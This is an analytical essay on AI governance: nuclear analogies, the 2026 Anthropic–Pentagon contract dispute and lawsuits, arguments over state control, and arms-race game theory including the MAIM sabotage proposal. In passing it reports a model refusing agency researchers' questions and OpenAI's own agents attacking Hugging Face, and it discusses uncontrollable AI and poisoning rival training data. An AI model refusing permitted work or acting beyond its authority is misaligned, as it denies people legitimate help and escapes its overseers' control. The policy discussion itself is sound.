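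Klyman and Piliero draw a more hopeful lesson from cyberspace, that governments can restrict behaviour even when they can't restrict a technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their countries would not steal intellectual property by hacking. A US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea similarly restricted dangerous manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves. Such promises last better as technology changes, but they are easy to break. Within about three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge.

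Biotechnology may be the best comparison for misuse. It is mostly beneficial, companies and universities develop it, and a small team could in principle cause enormous harm with it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also shows that countries can agree on a treaty without first experiencing an attack like Hiroshima. But that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying a different part of biological regulation, the assessments that scientists must complete before they make a pathogen more dangerous.

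None of these comparisons covers an AI system that pursues aims of its own. Kluth defends the use of nuclear metaphors, but he thinks they fail once AI models become players, because all the players in Cold War game theory were human and wanted to avoid catastrophe. Rehman agrees that nuclear strategy has no equivalent of the problem of keeping a superintelligent agent's aims compatible with a state's. The closest comparison is a pathogen, which spreads and changes without instructions from anyone but cannot read the plan for containing it, as an AI system might.

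## If AI is like a nuclear weapon, should the state control it?

In early 2026, a dispute over a military contract turned the nuclear analogy into an argument about who may own advanced AI. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration accepted many restrictions when it first bought Claude for classified work. The Trump administration kept two important ones when it expanded the deal in the summer of 2025. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved.

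The 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits on that use.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In a statement that Stratechery quotes, the company pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Ball gave the example of weather apps that sell their users' locations. He said that people have so far been protected mainly by the time an analyst needs to make sense of such data, and that AI removes this protection. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on engineering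 grounds. It said they might one day prove critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable, and it offered to help improve them.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could rule out any uses of its AI.

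On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

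The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to comply. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered the firms that rent it computers. The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower, covering only defence procurement. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

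OpenAI had announced its own agreement for classified work late on 27 February. Ball said the agreement lacked the contractual protections Anthropic had wanted and relied on technical safeguards, so that the model itself might detect and refuse a request for mass surveillance. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long argued for government oversight of AI, says the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the same terms for ending the contract that it had found intolerable from Anthropic. If OpenAI's safeguards do work, they give a company more power over the military than Anthropic ever had, because a model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation is a much bigger obstacle than a contract clause nobody can enforce.

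### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The Pentagon's only justification was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government no longer argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government's remaining complaint was that it didn't trust Anthropic, mainly because of the company's public criticism. She held that the government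 had punished Anthropic for protected speech without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military buying during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*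 (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product. By two votes to one, the judges held that the person need not intend any harm.

The evidence was thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what seem to be the same two episodes. She found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was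 reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law did require malice.

According to MeriTalk, the two rulings left Anthropic unable to hold Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*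 (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court needed to decide whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon. The D.C. Circuit was concerned that Claude might prove an unreliable part, a concern that also applies to helicopters. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The larger argument came from an outside group, a think tank aligned with Trump, whose filing supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

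### Submit or be broken

Ben Thompson had made that larger argument in Stratechery within days of Hegseth's announcement. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is on course to become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so. Thompson takes this from Amodei.
2. Power on that scale limits what a state can do to whoever holds it. The United States can bomb Iran, he writes, but not North Korea.
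3. No state will put up with a private organisation that is acquiring such power and insists on its independence.
4. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed and would like it to be an American champion. He calls his argument "basic and brutal", and most of it is a prediction about how states behave. But he also says Anthropic needs to align itself with this reality, and that he would rather not hand the future to Amodei. Wiblin objects that Thompson slips from describing what powerful people do into prescribing what everyone else should accept. This objection seems right about Thompson's conclusion, but it doesn't challenge his prediction.

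Noah Smith reaches the same conclusion from the state's monopoly on force, although Amodei is his friend. In Noahpinion, he argues that a government that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Smith says that if Anthropic alone had a superintelligence that obeyed it, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies each had one, they would rule as warlords. He thinks the companies can either overthrow the nation-state or submit to it.

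Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, appeals to democracy, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also points out that apparently simple limits require someone to judge what counts as autonomous or defensive, and he does not want a company to make that judgement.

Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz turned the argument into a parable. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) is set in an imagined 1945 in which the atomic bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a maker of fast food and weapons run by J. Robert Oppenheimer. President Truman wants to buy two bombs to end the war. Oppenheimer will sell him only a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any city, while the company keeps an arsenal without such switches. Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, but he thinks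 anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more.

### Whether the company has a bomb

All of these arguments except Luckey's are about a power that AI does not have yet. A government can sensibly prepare for that power, but it has time to write laws while it does so.

In an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark addressed why private firms should build AI for profit if it is like a nuclear weapon. He answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave. He cited Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test the company's models for knowledge of nuclear technology and keep dangerous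 information from reaching customers.

The factory comparison is a good argument against banning private AI, because nearly everything the factory makes is harmless. But it is a weak argument against state supervision, since a government that discovered a car factory could also make warheads would not leave the owner to decide what to ship.

Dwarkesh Patel, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, prefers to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Industrial strength decided several major wars, but the United States never concluded that it had to own every steelworks. It bought arms from private firms, restricted dangerous products such as explosives, and directed factories during the world wars. Smith could reply that no steelmaker ever had an army's worth of power in a single building. Patel's comparison therefore works best if several developers stay close together,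 and would fail if one got far ahead of everyone, including the government.

### Refusing to sell

Even if AI does become that powerful, refusing to sell it on certain terms is not a threat to the state. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that he had many others to choose from. In Torenberg's parable, Truman has no other supplier, so Oppenheimer's conditions are far more serious. McBombalds also installs a switch in the bomb, whereas Anthropic could not shut Claude down once the Pentagon had it. Finally, Oppenheimer never doubts that the bomb works, but Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because the AI might malfunction and endanger the forces using it.

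The parable is right that Anthropic keeps its own models, as McBombalds keeps its own bombs. But this is also a problem for Ben Thompson and Smith, because their remedy, a contract giving the military access to the models, would leave them in private hands. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, it would still have owned every model it had built and could have gone on to build better ones. The same is true of OpenAI, which did sign.

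Wiblin makes a related objection. A government that had just concluded that AI companies were building private nuclear weapons would worry about the whole industry. It would propose legislation and try to stop the designs from leaking to China. Instead, the Trump administration punished one company, Anthropic, and gave its rivals contracts. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had nonetheless begun deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

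A defender of Thompson could answer that a state confronts companies that defy it and has no reason to attack those that already cooperate. Thompson's premise does concern a company that asserts its independence. This explains why Anthropic came first, but it makes the argument about obedience, and a company can obey the government for years while becoming stronger than it. Separately, the singling-out of Anthropic is at least some evidence that fear of a private superweapon didn't motivate Hegseth at all.

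### Who decides what is lawful

Luckey's argument doesn't depend on a forecast, so these objections don't defeat it. It also has some support in the record. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions. Still, a commander under attack should not have to call Anthropic for permission, and this is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else.

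It is a much weaker reason to punish a company that declines. Wiblin says Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders command the army and that citizens must work on whatever those leaders want. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, but even he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In his view, the company can't supply a critical system and also reserve control over the system's lawful uses.

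Ball thinks "all lawful use" is a stranger demand than it sounds, because a missile contract contains no such term and the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, he says, the administration will decide until a court stops it. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. This shows that the limits were popular, but elections and laws decide what an army may do.

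Critics also accused people like Wiblin of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets in an emergency and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. The reply is sound, because a person can want safety rules for every developer without wanting one developer to lose its business over a contract.

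### More than two options

Ball grants that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier. In the essay that Smith excerpts, he says the rational response would have been to cancel the contract and explain why. He objects to the punishment because it threatens every company with losing its business if it rejects the government's terms. In his view, this destroys the principle of private property. He told EconTalk that the punishment would also hurt American firms abroad. Foreign customers distrust large Chinese technology companies because they see those companies as assets of the Chinese military, and they have trusted Microsoft because it is plainly separate from the US government.

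Smith replies that property rights cannot settle a question about the monopoly on force. He is right about nuclear weapons, which no private person may own. Ball's argument from property is therefore only as strong as the case that AI is something less than a nuclear weapon. But Ball's argument about the remedy does not depend on that case. If a government decides that no company should have advanced AI, it can pass a law banning all companies from having it and compensate them for any property it takes.

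Nine months after Thompson's essay, Anthropic had neither given in nor collapsed, the two options he described. Wiblin recorded his defence on 25 March and predicted that Anthropic would probably win an injunction. It won one the next day, which makes the charge that the company was naive to resist look weak. But Wiblin also hoped the case would set a precedent protecting the whole industry, and so far the D.C. Circuit has set the opposite precedent. None of this refutes Thompson, who was writing about a company much more powerful than Anthropic is now.

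### What nuclear law does

Derek Thompson told Clark that American law does not allow private companies to build nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, private companies do build them but do not own them.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed this monopoly for civilian purposes, letting private companies build and run power reactors under a federal licence, but kept the ban on private nuclear weapons. The 1954 act also lets the government take over a licensed plant if Congress declares a war or a national emergency, though it must pay fair compensation.

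Contractors nevertheless do most of the work on American warheads, in plants and laboratories that the government owns. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts. Some contractors have chosen to leave, including DuPont, which stopped running the Hanford plutonium works in 1946, and AT&T, which stopped running Sandia in 1993. The government found replacements and did not try to ruin either company. It could let them leave without much concern because it owned the bombs, the plants and the plutonium, all of which stayed behind.

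Both acts also control information. "Restricted data" includes all information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of their materials, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

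The hardest test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. That September, while the appeal was pending, a local newspaper printed similar information from another amateur, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on the case, so it is still unsettled whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of speech.

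### Where frontier models would fit

Neither of Hegseth's two threats relied on nuclear law. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others, as the government did with ventilators during the Covid pandemic. Such an order would clearly put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers. It is less clear whether it could make Anthropic supply a version of Claude without the limits, and Hegseth never tried.

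Anthropic called the two threats contradictory because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. Both could be true, since an army can depend on a product whose maker it distrusts. But the remedies conflict, because one secures the supply of Claude and the other cuts it off. An official who was ready to use either probably had no settled view of the danger.

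Placing frontier models in each legal category would lead to very different results.

| Category | What the law does | What would follow for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Only the government may own one | The state would own the models, and ordinary businesses would lose them unless Congress made exceptions |
| Restricted data | Knowledge is secret from birth | Researchers would need clearance to discuss training methods |
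| Power reactor | Private owners need a licence | Developers would have to show that a model is safe, but could still turn down military work |
| Essential supply | The government's orders come first | The Pentagon could demand priority, perhaps without any safeguards |
| Supply-chain risk | The government may exclude a supplier | The Pentagon would buy elsewhere, if it could find a model that qualified |

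The first category would fit a system that could defeat an army. Applied to anything less powerful, it would deprive the public of nearly everything Clark's factory makes. Restricted data would probably work even less well for AI than it did for the hydrogen bomb. Morland was one of a handful of amateurs, while thousands of researchers around the world understand how to train a language model, and many are outside American law.

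National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the court's ruling lets the government use supply-chain law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is also a supply-chain risk. Every frontier model is opaque and may refuse a request, so by this standard the Pentagon could exclude any developer, and in practice it would exclude those it distrusts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

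The reactor model suits Clark's factory best. It allows private ownership, puts a public body in charge of safety and applies to every company alike. It would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because a licence to operate does not determine whom the owner must serve. It also would not satisfy Smith, because the emperor Smith describes could hold a licence.

The remaining option is nationalization. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that it would follow if Silicon Valley took people's jobs and refused to help the military. The United States has done it before, when Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917. Their owners got them back in 1920. But a president would probably need authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do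 so without it.

State ownership would remove the danger of a private emperor, but it would do nothing about mass surveillance. The comparison with the bomb fails badly here, because a government can't use hydrogen bombs to watch or manage its own citizens. Americans have therefore had little to fear at home from their government's monopoly on them. The government could use AI to watch and manage citizens, and nationalization would leave no outside supplier to object. Ben Thompson, who wants Anthropic to give way, is also uneasy about surveillance and thinks new laws should deal with it. A law restricting the analysis of purchased data about Americans would bind a state laboratory as firmly as a private one. If such a law had already been in force, Anthropic would have had much less to refuse.

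## Race, Manhattan Project and deterrence: policies that follow from a winnable weapon

A government that took control of its AI companies would still have to decide how fast they should develop AI, knowing that other governments faced the same decision. If it believed that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, it would probably conclude that it had to be first. Calls for an American Manhattan Project rest on that belief, as do plans to sabotage any country that starts such a project.

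### One game, three sets of stakes

A simple game shows how much the decision to race for superintelligence depends on what leaders believe they would gain by winning. Two states each choose to race or hold back. The scores, invented for illustration, rate how good each outcome is for one state, and the same scores apply to the other state with the roles reversed.

| | Being first helps a little | The winner gets a superweapon | Nobody controls the result |
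|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Best choice | Depends on trust | Race | Hold back |

In the first column, if the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, because it scores 4 if the rival does the same and 0 if it doesn't. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. If p is lower, a state should race, even though both states would prefer that neither did. Inspections and hotlines can help by raising p.

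The only change in the second column is that a state that races alone scores 5, because it wins a superweapon. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any value of p. Trust no longer helps, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint scores 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Kluth used to describe a president who thinks nothing could be worse than losing to China.

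The third column covers the case where nobody can control the technology. A state racing alone scores 1, assuming it can stop if things look bad. If its rival races, a state scores −1 whether or not it races too. Holding back scores 3p more than racing on average, so it is never the worse choice, and the two are equal if the rival is certain to race.

The game leaves out a great deal. Companies do most of the racing, governments can slow down by degrees, and leaders learn as they go. Leaders may also disagree about which column they are in. A president who believed they were in the third column, but thought his rival believed they were in the second, would expect the rival to race and would see nothing to gain by holding back alone. Still, the game shows that when a speaker uses "superweapon" to mean a weapon that one state can win, the listener is led to reason from the second column, where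 racing is the only sensible policy.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put that reasoning to Congress in its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

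*U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) describes a proposal for Congress to provide multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give the project national priority. In practice, the government would have paid already competing firms to move faster. The proposal did not call for a secret city or state ownership of the result, so it had less in common with the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests.

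Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the idea by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Critics immediately objected that the commissioners had offered little evidence that China was racing for AGI in particular. Axios (2025) nevertheless found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

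Another difficulty is that the race has no clear finish line. The scientists at Los Alamos knew they had succeeded when the first test bomb exploded in July 1945. Nobody has an equivalent test for a machine that beats the sharpest minds "at every task", so a programme could spend money for years while its managers sincerely reported that they were nearly there. Senators might also think the race was lost or won depending on which benchmark they had seen most recently.

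Congress had not funded such a programme by 24 November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project, to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into a single research platform. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

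In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the Genesis Mission is mostly infrastructure, a shared tool that could make a lot of American research more productive, and AGI is not its stated goal. Other countries need not lose anything if American scientists design a better battery. The Manhattan Project analogy has therefore been used for two quite different policies, a race for a decisive weapon and a large science programme. The name may still cause alarm abroad. A Chinese analyst who reads that America's nuclear weapons laboratories are running a new Manhattan Project could understandably assume that its purpose is to build a weapon.

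### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think an openly declared race for superintelligence would be dangerous for the country that starts it. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI-built superweapon might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel those deterrents, leaving rivals at the state's mercy.

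A state that expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly may act before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They argue that a bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the builder keeps control of it, so rivals have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

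This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could escalate in steps:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Agents or hackers secretly degrade the work, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints.
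3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre itself.
5. The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the early steps, or the expectation of them, will be enough. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. These measures would make a limited attack less likely to escalate and give a country running ordinary commercial AI less reason to fear one.

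In the second column of the game, MAIM makes a solo victory less attractive. Suppose successful sabotage would reduce the racer's 5 points to 0. A one-in-five chance of success would lower the expected score to 4, the same as mutual restraint, and any higher chance would make racing alone worse than restraint. MAIM therefore would not have to work every time, and a good chance of success might be enough, as with Brodie's nuclear retaliation.

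But the threat has to be believable, and several critics doubt that it would be. In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and Iskander Rehman questioned the parallel with MAD. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, when it has little left to lose. Under MAIM, a state that is still safe and prosperous would have to strike a nuclear power first because of something that power might achieve, and its leader could easily decide to wait another month.

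In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that for deterrence to work, a government tempted to build superintelligence must be confident that at least one rival takes the prospect seriously, that this rival will act to stop it, and that the action will either succeed or lead to total war. Mowshowitz thinks history gives reason to doubt the second condition. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and a bomb is a much clearer danger than a training run.

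Even a government willing to enforce the red line could struggle to tell when a rival had crossed it, because a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear explosion, looks much like the development of the next commercial model. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2025 that MAIM's trigger, a project close to letting AI improve itself without human help, is too vague and too late. Rivals might have very little time to notice it and respond. He wanted states to set clearer lines at an earlier stage of development. But an earlier line would forbid more kinds of useful AI, so companies and their governments would fight harder against it.

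Detection is a related but separate problem. Frontier training currently takes enormous data centres that a satellite can photograph, and Mowshowitz grants that nobody is trying very hard to hide them. He expects this could change, especially if a state accepted some loss of efficiency to spread the work out. Satellite photographs also don't show what the chips are computing. OpenAI needed about a week in July 2026 to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service would be taking a risk by relying on knowing more about the company's models than the company did.

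Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, insiders will have less influence as AI does and checks more of the work, and serious defence will make hacking harder. He asks what a delay of a few months would be worth. The obvious precedent is the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. The operation may still have been worthwhile, since a delay can give diplomats time. But under MAIM, sabotage is supposed to make the racing state fail, not just delay it.

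Hendrycks and colleagues recognise these difficulties, and list defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which have no clear boundary or final solution. Their further claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers is hard to accept. Each could surely attack the other's data centres, as it could attack almost anything else, but neither government has said that it would do so to stop a training run, and an unannounced threat deters little. Mowshowitz concludes more modestly that it would be sensible to have the option ready, but that making it stable would be hard even with both governments' support.

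### What talking about a race does

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge worried about the word "race" long before any of these plans. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes three dangers.

The first danger comes from the rhetoric alone, even if nobody is really racing. Talk of a race encourages governments to look for the quickest way to win and discourages them from consulting widely about what AI should be for. It can also start a race by persuading another country that it is already in one. The second danger comes from an actual race, in which developers cut corners on safety and rivals become more likely to fight. The third, which would remain even if the race were safe, is that somebody wins and a small group acquires enormous power over everyone else.

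Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested talking about AI as a shared priority for the good of the world, but this would do little to reassure a general who thinks of AI as a decisive weapon. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman offer him a better argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) because they start from his assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then have to regard an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the project was finished. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its system. Even a successful one would give so few people so much power that it could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

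They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather cooperate if it could be sure of the other. The game gives the same result once the leaders have some doubt about control. Suppose a superintelligence obeys its builder with probability c, and both states score −1 if it doesn't, whoever built it. Racing alone then scores 5c − (1 − c), or 6c − 1, on average, which exceeds the 4 points from mutual restraint only if c is greater than 5/6. If a leader thinks c is 1/2, he scores 2 on average by racing alone, 0.5 if both race and −0.5 by holding back alone. He should hold back if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will too.

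With these numbers, someone who favors racing must be either very confident about control or very pessimistic about the rival. Supporters of racing are usually pessimistic about the rival. If the rival is sure to race, racing scores better than holding back in this version of the game for any value of c above zero. Supporters can accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about the danger and reply that restraint requires some way to check on China, which nobody has yet built. The argument then turns to verification, which is probably the right thing to argue about.

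Aschenbrenner also replies that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. This is true in principle, but it depends on a leader willing to give up some of the lead for safety. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI security because he disliked part of the text. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

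The weakening of Trump's order on frontier models is the best single piece of evidence that race talk lowers safety standards. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The order he signed on 2 June instead asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. Trump himself had given the race as his reason, but it may not have been the only one, and a politician who had already decided against a rule could cite China because it was convenient. The White House had been fighting over the order for weeks, and the industry would have wanted a shorter review even without a Chinese rival.

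### Whether China is in the same race

All of this assumes that China is also racing to build AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there is little sign of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world. Chinese policy documents partly support him. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for use, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An equivalent target for superintelligence is hard to find. Kyle Chan's remark about "a different kind of race" describes the same emphasis on adoption.

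Some Chinese companies, however, do say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it his goal, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI in September 2025 as a step toward superintelligence. A government that only wants better factories could still end up with a superintelligence built by one of its companies. It could also change its mind quickly, and outsiders might not find out. People who think the race is real are right that published plans cannot settle the question.

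They can also cite more concrete evidence. In a joint report dated 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the release of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, supported by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on them. The report's foreword compares this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural American networks years before Congress paid to remove it. The committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, partly because no American open-weight model is as good for the price.

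This is good evidence of rivalry, but the rivalry is over customers, and a country can win it without building a superintelligence or anyone losing control of one. The remedies differ too. The report's first group of recommendations is for building an American alternative, and a cheap open model for small businesses is nearly the opposite of a secret weapons programme.

The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China is following closely behind the United States, and an American sprint to AGI would partly speed up China too, at least until Washington found a way to prevent the copying. The finding is a strong argument for better security at American companies but a rather weak one for going faster.

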